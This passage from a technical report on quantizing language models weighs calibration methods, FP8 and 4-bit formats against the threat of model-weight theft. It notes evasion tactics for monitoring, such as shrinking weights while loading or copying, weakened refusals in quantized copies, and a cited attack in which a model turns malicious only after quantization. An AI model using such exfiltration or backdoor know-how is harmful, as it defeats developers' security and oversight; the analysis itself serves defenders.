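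In a later comparison, *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) found a clear advantage for AWQ over GPTQ at 3 bits but not at 4. They measured average accuracy on ten tasks for several models with up to 8 billion weights. For the five models with valid results throughout, the average was 65.0 percent before quantization. At 4 bits it was 64.1 percent with AWQ and 63.8 percent with GPTQ. At 3 bits it was 60.9 percent with AWQ and 57.7 percent with GPTQ.

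Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the general calibration text with material resembling the test questions. At 3 bits, this changed the average by -0.04 points for AWQ and +0.23 for GPTQ, and at 4 bits the changes were smaller than 0.1 points. Individual models varied more, and their 3-bit GPTQ results changed by between -1.0 and +1.6 points. A thief using either method would therefore gain little, on average, from choosing the text carefully.

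### Round-to-nearest at 8 and 4 bits

Round-to-nearest is the simplest method that needs no data. Kogan's *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) compared it with other methods on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. These are the average scores on six common tasks, in percent:

| Version | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, original | 66.1 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| 8 bits, round-to-nearest | 66.1 | 71.6 | 74.1 |
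| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 64.3 | 70.5 | 73.9 |
| 4 bits, bitsandbytes (no data) | 65.6 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 65.1 | 70.9 | 73.3 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 65.3 | 71.5 | 73.8 |

At 8 bits, round-to-nearest left no measurable loss for calibration to reduce. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest did worse than the other methods on the two smaller models but not on the largest, which is the closest in size to a frontier model.

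On the 70B model, 4-bit round-to-nearest raised perplexity from 3.94 to 8.19, while AWQ raised it only to 4.58. The task scores only partly reflect this weakness of round-to-nearest. Kogan found that most of the damage came from very few weights. Keeping part of a single layer at 8 bits brought the 70B model's accuracy almost back to normal and added less than 0.05 bits per weight.

### Better rounding from the weights alone

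The software package bitsandbytes offers a 4-bit format called NF4 (NormalFloat). Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve centered near zero, so if the format's 16 values were evenly spaced, those far from zero would represent few weights. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced NF4, spaced the values according to the quantiles of a normal distribution so that each would represent about the same number of weights. According to *Towards Green AI* (2026), bitsandbytes splits a table into blocks of, for example, 64 weights, divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, and stores the nearest of the 16 values. These values are the same for every model, so quantization requires no calibration data.

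*QLoRA* called NF4 information-theoretically optimal for normally distributed weights. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, showed that this is not quite right, because dividing the weights in each block by the largest value makes their distribution depend on the block size. As a result, NF4 does not use its codes equally often. Yoshida also found that formats that did use them equally often performed worse on language models.

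Half-quadratic quantization (HQQ) keeps evenly spaced values but shifts them to fit the weights better. In *Half-Quadratic Quantization of Large Machine Learning Models*, Badri and Shaji fix each group's scale and adjust its zero-point, the offset that shifts the grid. They look for an offset that brings most restored weights very close to the originals, even if a few outliers end up farther away. The method raises each error to the power 0.7 instead of squaring it, so large errors count for less. It alternates between setting the outlying errors aside and averaging what remains to get a new offset, for up to 20 rounds.

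Badri and Shaji report that HQQ quantized Llama-2-70B in less than five minutes, over 50 times faster than GPTQ. In their tests with groups of 64, the 4-bit model had a perplexity of 3.19 with HQQ, 3.20 with AWQ and 3.23 with GPTQ. At 3 bits, perplexity was 3.45 with HQQ and 3.70 with GPTQ.

The weights contain some of the information that AWQ gets from calibration text. Muller, Bich and colleagues (2025) found in *SINQ* that the spread of the weights in a channel predicts the average size of its input. During training, each update to a weight depends on the input it multiplies, so the inputs influence the final weights. Channels with large inputs tend to have weights with a small spread, which may be why Lin and colleagues gained so little by keeping the channels with the largest weights at higher precision.

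SINQ, the method that Muller and colleagues built on this finding, gives each channel a factor of its own in addition to the usual group scales. It evens out the spread of the rows and columns in turn, then rounds to the nearest value. The channel factors do roughly the job of AWQ's *s*, but SINQ calculates them without running the model. The table shows average accuracy on three tests for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models:

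| Method | Calibration text | 14B, 4 bits | 32B, 4 bits | 14B, 3 bits | 32B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | | 73.3 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Round-to-nearest | No | 72.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 65.8 |
| NF4 | No | 72.8 | 74.9 | | |
| HQQ | No | 72.7 | 74.6 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| SINQ | No | 72.5 | 75.2 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| GPTQ | Yes | 72.7 | 74.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 |
| AWQ | Yes | 72.6 | 74.9 | | |

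At 4 bits, the best methods that use no calibration data matched those that do. At 3 bits, SINQ was slightly ahead of GPTQ, while round-to-nearest lost almost ten points on the 32B model. The 4-bit comparison slightly favors SINQ, because its copy of the 32B model took up 20.7 GB of memory, compared with 20.0 GB for the GPTQ and AWQ copies.

Muller and colleagues also quantized Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model. SINQ cut its memory use from 470 GB to 134 GB at 4 bits and 111 GB at 3 bits. Perplexity rose from 5.37 to 5.58 at 4 bits and 6.27 at 3 bits, compared with 5.65 and 10.11 for round-to-nearest. Neither method uses calibration tokens, so both avoid GPTQ's difficulty with rarely used experts.

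*CafeQ* (Sun, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that needs no calibration data. It learns a transformation for each weight table that makes the weights easier to round, and the model reverses the transformation as it runs. Google's Gemma 2 9B averaged 63.9 on a set of benchmarks before quantization, 62.4 at 4 bits and 61.7 at 3. In a separate 4-bit test on the 2B version, without dividing the weights into small groups, CafeQ scored 45.3 and GPTQ scored 43.7.

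### Text that the model writes itself

The model can also generate its own calibration text. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text and let it continue freely. A language model learns to imitate its training data, so its output may represent that data better than a random sample of the web.

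The researchers generated 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from each of five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, then quantized the models to 4 bits. With AWQ, average accuracy was 63.3 percent whether they calibrated on web text or the model's own text, compared with 63.8 percent for the original models. Calibrating on random tokens still gave 62.6 percent. Results with GPTQ were more mixed. Self-generated text gave higher accuracy than web text on Gemma 2B (59.9 percent versus 58.7) but lower accuracy on Mistral 7B (65.9 versus 66.8).

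At the price RAND used in 2024, generating the 128 sequences would cost less than $1.32. An intruder who could run the model but had no internet connection could therefore still use AWQ or GPTQ.

### Whether withholding data would stop a thief

Calibration data does improve some copies. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 4-bit round-to-nearest, which uses no calibration data, averaged 63.1 on the same five models, one point behind AWQ. At 3 bits it averaged 54.4 and trailed AWQ by 6.5 points. The gap was widest for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, where accuracy fell from 67.2 to 49.4 with round-to-nearest and to 63.1 with AWQ. SignRound V2, which uses calibration text to adjust its rounding repeatedly, averaged 62.9 at 3 bits, two points above AWQ.

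That comparison did not include the more careful methods that need no data, which would probably have narrowed the gap but are less dependable. Muller and colleagues found that HQQ ruined Llama-3-70B at 3 bits, raising its perplexity from 2.86 to 85.64, while SINQ raised it only to 4.52. As with GPTQ, small models lose more quality. Even with CafeQ, Gemma 2 2B dropped from 48.0 to 39.1 at 3 bits.

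Hard reasoning may expose losses that ordinary tests miss. Muller and colleagues gave 4-bit copies of Qwen3-14B problems from two years of the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. The original model solved 70 percent, the SINQ copy 68, the NF4 and HQQ copies 63 each, and the round-to-nearest copy 58. With only 60 problems, differences of a few points could be chance. They included no copies made with calibration text in this test, so the results don't show how much such text would have helped.

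In tests by Jiang and colleagues, only methods that used calibration data left the models usable below 3 bits, and even AWQ and GPTQ failed at 2 bits. But the successful methods used general text from a public collection, so a developer would not have prevented this quantization by keeping its own training data secret.

If an owner somehow kept all suitable calibration text from a thief, the thief would probably find a 3-bit copy less attractive than a 4-bit one. For a trillion weights, the extra bit per weight adds 125 GB, which takes about 28 hours to transfer at 10 megabits per second. This might give the owner more time to notice the theft, but the thief would still end up with a good copy.

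The main barrier to quantizing a model is access to its original weights, because the simplest methods need nothing else. Round-to-nearest can process the weights in groups of 128, one group at a time. For each group, it reads 256 bytes of 16-bit weights and writes 66 bytes, 64 for the 4-bit codes and 2 for the scale. It never runs the model, so it doesn't need a tokenizer, a description of the layers or a GPU. A program that could read the weight file could therefore shrink it while copying it.

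The rounding can also happen as a model loads. Kogan points out that a server with four H100 chips can round Llama 3.1 405B to 4 bits while loading it and then run it, even though the 16-bit version is far too large for the server's memory. The owner's monitoring system might then record only a server reading the weights, with no separate quantization job.

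## Converting Llama 3.1 405B to FP8 for serving

Companies that serve a model to many customers often store its weights in 8 bits, which saves less memory than using 4 bits but barely reduces quality. Meta's July 2024 release of Llama 3.1 405B is a well-documented example, because Meta published the weights, the conversion code and an account of what went wrong.

### Fitting the model on one server

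Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 GB in the 16-bit BF16 format. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 GB of chip memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the original therefore had to run on 16 chips in two servers, with a slower connection between the servers than inside each one. According to *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta made the 8-bit floating-point (FP8) version so that the model could run on a single server.

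The model would take up 405 GB if every weight were stored in 8 bits. Meta was more cautious and left the first and last transformer blocks in 16 bits. In the other blocks, it converted the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, but not the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. About 325 billion weights ended up in FP8 and 80 billion in BF16, so Meta's copy takes up roughly 485 GB, or 60 percent of the original.

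Two weeks later, the company Neural Magic released an FP8 copy of the base model, the version not trained for conversation. Converting nearly every layer this way reduces the size to about 410 GB. According to Neural Magic's *Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-FP8* (2024), the copy kept 98.7 percent of the original's average score on a standard set of tests.

### E4M3 and E5M2

FP8 comes in two versions, each named for its number of exponent bits, which set a value's size, and mantissa bits, which hold its digits. The ranges below follow from the exponent limits listed in *Unit Scaling* (2023).

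| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | about 0.002 |
| E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | about 0.000015 |

E4M3 has eight evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next, so rounding changes a number by at most about 6 percent over most of the range. E5M2 has only four, and the error can reach 11 percent. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), which specifies both formats, recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, the slopes used in training. Floating-point formats usually reserve the highest exponent for infinity and invalid results. E4M3 uses most of the codes with that exponent for ordinary numbers, which raises its maximum from 240 to 448.

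The gaps between FP8 values grow with the numbers, whereas integers are evenly spaced. This makes FP8 much less sensitive to outliers. Suppose a weight of 0.01 shares a scale with a much larger weight:

| Format | 0.01 restored, largest weight 0.9 | 0.01 restored, largest weight 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers, -127 to 127 | 0.0071 | 0 |
| E4M3 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Integers are more accurate than FP8 for weights close to the largest one, but they lose the small weights when an outlier stretches the scale. FP8 preserves small weights better, so it doesn't need the small groups that 4-bit formats rely on.

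### Scales for weights and activations

The simplest FP8 scheme is per-tensor scaling, which uses one scale for a whole table of weights. Meta found that a separate scale for each row worked better. A row in this model's feedforward layers has at least 16,384 weights, so a 32-bit scale adds at most 0.002 bits per weight.

Weights don't change once training ends, so the software can calculate their scales in advance. Activations differ for every token. Static scaling fixes their scales beforehand, usually from calibration text. Dynamic scaling finds each token's largest activation as the token arrives, which takes a little extra computation but needs no calibration text. The documentation of nm-vllm, a version of the vLLM serving software, shows a dynamic FP8 conversion in a few lines of code with an empty list of calibration examples.

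Meta used dynamic scales, but hard-to-predict tokens, such as dates, sometimes produced very large activations. These increased the scale, and as a result many smaller values rounded to zero, which caused errors in the model's output. Meta solved this by capping the scale at 1,200, which preserves the small values but clips the largest.

Without the cap, the model still scored well on standard benchmarks but occasionally produced corrupted answers. Meta therefore generated 100,000 responses with the BF16 and FP8 versions and scored them with a reward model, which rates the quality of answers. With the cap, the two versions' scores had almost the same distribution.

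NVIDIA later used static scales in the attention layers and stored the model's working memory of earlier tokens in FP8. NVIDIA's *Boosting Llama 3.1 405B Performance up to 1.44x* reports that this version ran up to 1.44 times as fast as Meta's, with the same score on MMLU. A thief who left the activations unrounded would avoid the trouble Meta had with them.

### Half a million evaluations in 2024

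The largest early study of these formats was by Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*. They ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Their FP8 and INT8 (8-bit integer) versions rounded both weights and activations, while INT4 rounded only the weights, using GPTQ with groups of 128. FP8 used plain round-to-nearest and no calibration data. These are the scores for the 405B model:

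| Version | Leaderboard V1 | Leaderboard V2 | Arena-Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, original | 86.8 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 86.8 |
| FP8 | 86.9 | 48.7 | 66.9 | 87.0 |
| INT8 | 86.2 | 47.9 | 64.6 | 86.9 |
| INT4 | 86.8 | 48.2 | 66.5 | 85.1 |

The two leaderboards are collections of academic tests, and the second is harder. Arena-Hard uses another language model to judge answers to 500 difficult prompts, and HumanEval tests programming. The FP8 versions scored practically the same as the originals. INT4 did better than INT8 on three of the four measures, probably because INT8 also rounds activations, which are harder to round than weights. The smallest model's scores fell more, and its INT4 version kept 96.1 percent of the original score on the second leaderboard.

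Small differences in scores on such tests can come from how people run them. vLLM (2024) measured 95.4 percent for Meta's FP8 copy on the GSM8K mathematics problems and compared this with Meta's published 96.8 percent for the original. Kurtić and colleagues, who tested both versions themselves, got 95.8 percent for FP8 and 96.0 percent for BF16. Most of the apparent loss in the first comparison may therefore not have come from quantization.

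### Long inputs and other languages

Most of the 2024 tests used short texts. Kurtić and colleagues included RULER, which has inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but they averaged the results over all lengths and left out the 405B model because of the cost. INT4 lowered the two smaller models' average scores by less than two points.

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with 7 to 72 billion weights on long inputs, in part by hiding a piece of information in a long text and asking the model to find it. Over all tasks, the average loss was less than 1 point for both 8-bit methods, 1.8 for AWQ, 2.7 for 4-bit GPTQ and 6.9 for NF4, the bitsandbytes format. The 4-bit losses grew with the length of the input. At 128,000 tokens, the average drop in retrieval accuracy was as much as 23 percent.

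Llama 3.1 70B lost the most accuracy, falling 59 points with NF4 on a retrieval test covering 26 languages. In Kogan's short tests, a 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of the same model had lost only 0.7 points. Qwen2.5 72B, which is about the same size, gained 0.6 points with NF4 on the multilingual test, so neither the method nor the size of a model is enough to predict the loss.

Losses were also larger outside English. With NF4, average retrieval accuracy fell by 14 points in other widely used languages, while no 4-bit method lost more than 4.6 points in English. A thief interested in long documents or large codebases would have good reason to choose AWQ over NF4 and to test the copy before relying on it.

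Even 8-bit copies did worse than the originals on some tests. When Mekala and colleagues asked for short stories that met up to 39 requirements, the share of requirements met was 1.8 percentage points lower for FP8 copies than for the originals. An INT8 copy of Llama 3.1 70B scored 11.1 points lower than the original on a test of claims about whole novels, although the unquantized models averaged little better than guessing on it.

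### Reasoning and agents

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, so small errors have more chances to build up. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that aggressive quantization made these chains longer and less accurate. On one benchmark, a 3-bit GPTQ copy of a model with 1.5 billion weights wrote 32 percent more than the original. A 14-billion-weight model degraded less, losing 4 percent in average accuracy at 3 bits with AWQ. The paper suggests that the extra reasoning causes some of the errors, since penalizing words typical of overthinking reduced errors.

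The effect is much smaller at 8 bits. *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) found that INT8 hardly changed the length of the reasoning in most tests of two small models. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared INT8 and INT4 copies of L1, another small reasoning model. The INT4 copy did so much worse on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions that the rest of the study used only INT8.

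Agents use tools and act over many steps, so they can fail in more ways, but they can also notice an error and try again. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four coding models competition problems and let them run their programs before submitting. They found no statistically significant loss from 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ, though the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fell from 13.9 percent to 10.7 percent with AWQ and 11.0 percent with GPTQ. Even the unquantized models solved few of the 115 problems, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of a few points.

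Quantization changed how the agents worked more than it changed their scores. Over three runs, the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. With AWQ, it solved 25, all after running code. Testing its programs may have made up for weaker first attempts. Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, instead tried to run code less often after quantization.

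*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested models on reproducing known software security flaws, a skill that a thief might want. Four of five quantized copies, two in FP8 and two in INT4, came within one successful run of their originals, and the fifth, in FP8, had four more successful runs than its original. Most were also faster. Qwen 3.5 27B's median run time fell from 2,777 seconds to 1,508 in FP8 and 1,574 in INT4. But one FP8 copy did not guard its test programs against hanging, and in two of three runs on one task, a stuck program blocked the agent until the run ended. The paper's hypothesis is that quantization impairs precautions like this before it impairs reasoning about the flaw.

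Other results are less favorable to quantized agents. In *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025), rounding weights and activations to INT8 made each step of a research agent 45 percent faster, but the agent made more mistakes in mathematics and in formatting its commands. Its success rate fell sharply, and it retried 3.5 times as often. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit agents whose tools sometimes stopped working, and neither precision was consistently better at recovering. With one prompt, the two copies recovered equally often on the nine tasks that both could do when the tools worked. The 8-bit copy still scored 28.3 points higher over all twenty tasks because it could do more of them when the tools worked.

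For a thief, an 8-bit copy is close to a full substitute for the original on most of these tests, especially with unrounded activations. A 4-bit copy is usually good too, but it carries a larger risk of failing at one particular kind of work. (Models trained to work in 4 bits are a separate case.)

### Refusals and other safety behavior

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and quantization can disturb that behavior without affecting general ability much. At 8 bits, the measured changes are small. Meta quantized Llama Guard 3, a model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content, to INT8. The INT8 version caught 92.5 percent of harmful English examples, down from 93.1 percent, without raising more false alarms. In other languages, the rate fell from 80.5 to 78.5 percent.

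Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested copies of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In 7 of 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the main measure of text quality stayed level or improved. The table gives the change in refusal rate for three of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits |
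|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | -61.8 | -68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -22.7 | -20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | -15.9 | -12.3 |

The number of bits alone does not explain these losses. Kadadekar also tested Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format that uses somewhat more than 4 bits per weight. It changed refusal rates, as scored by a judge model, by at most 2.7 points, compared with at most 2.6 for llama.cpp's 8-bit format. AWQ and GPTQ fit their rounding to calibration text, which may contain few refusals, but the study did not test whether this explains the losses.

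In the table, the larger models lost less, though Phi-2, with 2.7 billion weights, lost 55 points under GPTQ. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. It calls the evidence on safety mixed, since moderate quantization has sometimes made models harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that compression can either strengthen or weaken refusals. The large losses in small models are therefore a poor guide to how quantization would affect a frontier model.

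Weaker refusals would matter little to most thieves, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. They matter more to the owner, because customers use the quantized copy and safety tests on the original may not apply to it. An insider could also exploit differences between the two versions. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization.

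### More servers with a complete model

The smaller file saves a thief some time, but far less than a 4-bit copy would. These are the transfer times for Llama 3.1 405B on a connection limited to 10 megabits per second:

| Version | Size | Transfer time | Chips that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 810 GB | 7.5 days | 16 H100s |
| Meta's FP8 | about 485 GB | 4.5 days | 8 H100s |
| FP8 in nearly all layers | about 410 GB | 3.8 days | 8 H100s |
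| 4 bits, groups of 128 | about 209 GB | 1.9 days | 2 H200s |

The configuration in the last row is also practical. NVIDIA ran a 4-bit AWQ copy on two H200 chips with 141 GB of memory each, and that copy matched Meta's FP8 copy on MMLU.

FP8 has a larger effect on how many machines hold the whole model. Suppose a company runs Llama 3.1 405B on 200 servers with eight H100s each. In BF16, each copy spans two servers, so there are 100 copies and no server holds a complete one in GPU memory. In FP8, there are 200 copies, one in each server. An intruder who took over one server, or any employee or contractor with full control of it, could then read the entire model from its memory. Splitting the model between two servers, as BF16 requires, is only a modest obstacle, because both probably run the same software and have the same weaknesses.

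Copies also spread between companies. More than 25 partners offered services for Meta's new models on the day of release. One hosting company served the 405B model in FP8, according to Fireworks AI's *What quantization format is used for the Llama 3.1 405B model?*, and Dell ran the FP8 version on one of its own eight-H100 servers. This did not harm Meta, which had published the weights for anyone to download. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret but sells access through several cloud providers has the same financial reasons to use compact copies, and each provider adds machines and staff to protect.

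By 2026, FP8 was a common format for new models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists FP8 versions of models from Alibaba, IBM, NVIDIA, MiniMax and other developers. Some models were never released in 16-bit form. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, as one of the first large language models native to FP8. A thief would start with a file of about 671 GB rather than 1.3 TB, and quantizing it to 4 bits would only halve it.

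### Converting the weights during loading

A company can avoid keeping an FP8 file by converting the weights every time a server starts. NVIDIA did this while training its Nemotron models, in a stage where the model repeatedly generates answers and learns from them. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how the software creates placeholders that take up no memory, then loads the BF16 weights, calculates a scale for each table and casts the weights to FP8. The chips never have to hold the complete BF16 model, which would not fit. Generation ran 1.8 times as fast as in BF16.

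The conversion is quick because it needs only simple arithmetic on each weight. A drive that reads 5 GB per second could supply all 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B in under three minutes. The method appears to help an owner worried about theft, because it leaves no compact file on disk for someone to copy.

But every server must then keep the 810 GB original on its own disk or fetch it over the network, so far more machines have access to the best version of the model. If the 200 servers in the example all fetched the file at startup, they would move 162 TB across the internal network, and an intruder's extra copy would be hard to notice in that traffic. Each server would also still hold the compact version in its chip memory.

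Keeping the FP8 file off the servers protects little, since an intruder could shrink the original while copying it. It is probably safer to convert the model once, on a closely guarded machine, and send only the FP8 file to the servers. A thief who broke into a server would find a smaller file to take, but the original would be on one machine instead of 200.

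## Models released in four bits, from gpt-oss to Kimi

Meta converted Llama 3.1 405B to 8 bits after training it. A developer can also train a model to work at low precision, so that the compact version is the finished product. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Both companies published files with most of the weights already in four bits.

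### Four-bit experts in gpt-oss-120b

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model with 116.8 billion weights, of which it uses 5.1 billion for each token. Each of its 36 layers contains 128 experts, and the router picks four. OpenAI put the expert weights in MXFP4 and lists how many weights each part of the model contains. If everything outside the experts is in 16 bits, the sizes are:

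| Part | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 114.71 billion | 4.25 | 60.9 GB |
| Attention | 0.96 billion | 16 | 1.9 GB |
| Tables that turn tokens into numbers and back | 1.16 billion | 16 | 2.3 GB |
| Whole model | 116.83 billion | 4.46 on average | 65.2 GB |

The total is within 0.2 percent of the published file size of 60.8 GiB, or about 65.3 GB. The experts hold 98 percent of the weights, so leaving the other parts in 16 bits makes the file only about 5 percent larger. The released version fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory, while a 16-bit version of the whole model would take up 234 GB and need at least three.

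OpenAI quantized the expert weights during post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a text-prediction model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. The finished model came close to OpenAI's closed model o4-mini in tests of coding and tool use. But OpenAI's benchmark tables do not include a 16-bit version of gpt-oss-120b, so it is unknown how much using four bits reduced performance.

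### How training gets past the rounding

Quantization-aware training keeps a rounded version of each weight and a more precise master version. The model calculates its outputs with the rounded weight, and training adjusts the master weight. Rounding has no useful slope, so the straight-through estimator calculates the slope of the training error at the rounded weight and uses it to correct the master weight, as if the two weights were the same.

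Suppose a weight has to turn an input of 2 into an output of 0.4, so its ideal value is 0.2. The master weight starts at 0.26, and with a scale of 0.1 it rounds to 0.3. The output is then 0.6, which is 0.2 too high. The slope of the squared error is 2 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. If each correction is a hundredth of the slope, the master weight falls by 0.008.

| Step | Master weight | Rounded weight | Output | Correction |
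|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.3 | 0.6 | -0.008 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.3 | 0.6 | -0.008 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first correction doesn't change the rounded weight. The second takes the master weight below 0.25, so the rounded weight drops to 0.2. Without a master weight, ordinary rounding would have erased both corrections, because they are much smaller than the gap of 0.1 between neighboring values.

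In a real model, billions of weights change together, so training can adjust some weights to make up for the rounding errors in others. GPTQ does something similar, but it works on one layer at a time and is designed only to preserve that layer's outputs. Quantization-aware training works on the whole model and can directly improve its answers.

A weight may never settle. If the ideal value in the example were 0.25, the output would always be too high or too low, and the master weight would keep crossing the boundary. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) tested a remedy for this oscillation while training a model with the design of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two releases. The loss (a measure of prediction error) was 3.3283 with 16-bit training and 3.3418 with a strong MXFP4 recipe. Adding the remedy lowered the MXFP4 loss to 3.3350, halving the gap.

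### The scales in MXFP4 and NVFP4

MXFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, so it takes up 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4 stores one for every 16, so it takes up 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits. A trillion weights therefore take up 531 GB in MXFP4 and 562.5 GB in NVFP4. NVFP4 uses 31 GB more, but its blocks are smaller and its scales are finer because they are E4M3 numbers instead of powers of two. *Golden Ruler* (2026) points out that E4M3 has eight scales for every one in MXFP4.

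For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.9, the ideal scale is 0.9/6, or 0.15, because the largest 4-bit value is 6. MXFP4 has to use either a scale of 0.125, which clips the weight to 0.75, or a scale of 0.25, which rounds it to 1.0. NVFP4 can use a scale of 0.15625, which restores it as about 0.94.

E4M3 covers a much narrower range than MXFP4's powers of two. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains that NVFP4 therefore adds a 32-bit scale for each whole table of weights to bring the block scales into range. In a table of ten million weights, this scale adds about 0.000003 bits per weight.

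### Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that quantization often causes large performance losses in reasoning models because they write long outputs. Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training during post-training, rounding the experts' weights to 4-bit integers (INT4) but leaving the activations unrounded. The company reports that this makes the model generate text about twice as fast.

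Moonshot also ran all its published benchmarks in INT4. The model's score of 71.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, therefore includes any loss from quantization. Someone who copied the same weights from a server would get that performance without quantizing anything.

The weights of Kimi K2 Thinking take up 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for the first Kimi K2 (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). Artificial Analysis (2025) explains that the earlier K2 models were in FP8, so the switch to INT4 reduced the size by less than half. A 16-bit version would take up about 2 TB. Artificial Analysis also suggests that integers were chosen because Nvidia chips older than the Blackwell generation do not support 4-bit floating-point formats.

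### The leading open models of late 2026

Moonshot moved to MXFP4 for Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026. *Kimi K3* gives broad hardware compatibility as the reason for combining MXFP4 weights with 8-bit activations. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 TB, which works out to 4.46 bits per weight. Pure MXFP4 uses 4.25, so a small share of the weights must be at higher precision. If those weights are in 16 bits, they make up about 2 percent of the model.

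Despite its four-bit weights, K3 came close to the best closed models of that summer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, K3 scored 93.5 percent, compared with 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level questions, where it scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails both models overall.

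The format of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is less certain. Moonshot published the weights in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training, without repeating the initial training or adding weights. The format is therefore probably still MXFP4. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is labeled "8-bit precision", but this may refer to the activations or to the way the file packs two 4-bit codes into each byte. If the weights were in 8 bits, the file would be about 2.8 TB.

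Amazon released Ergo, its first large open model, on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo ranks first among American open models on all seven coding benchmarks in the announcement. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) says the model has 1.1 trillion weights and that Amazon optimized it for its own chips, which may have influenced the choice of format. The precision of the released weights is unclear.

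| Model | Weights | Format of the experts | Released file | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | MXFP4 | 65 GB | 234 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | INT4 | 594 GB | about 2 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | MXFP4 | 1.56 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | probably MXFP4 | probably about 1.6 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | unclear | 0.58 TB in MXFP4, 1.1 TB in 8 bits | 2.2 TB |

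### A compact copy on the servers

These developers released their weights publicly, so theft was not a concern. But a company that kept such a model secret would have to put the 4-bit weights on every group of machines that served it. An intruder who could read those weights would not need the calibration data, software or spare chip otherwise required to quantize the model.

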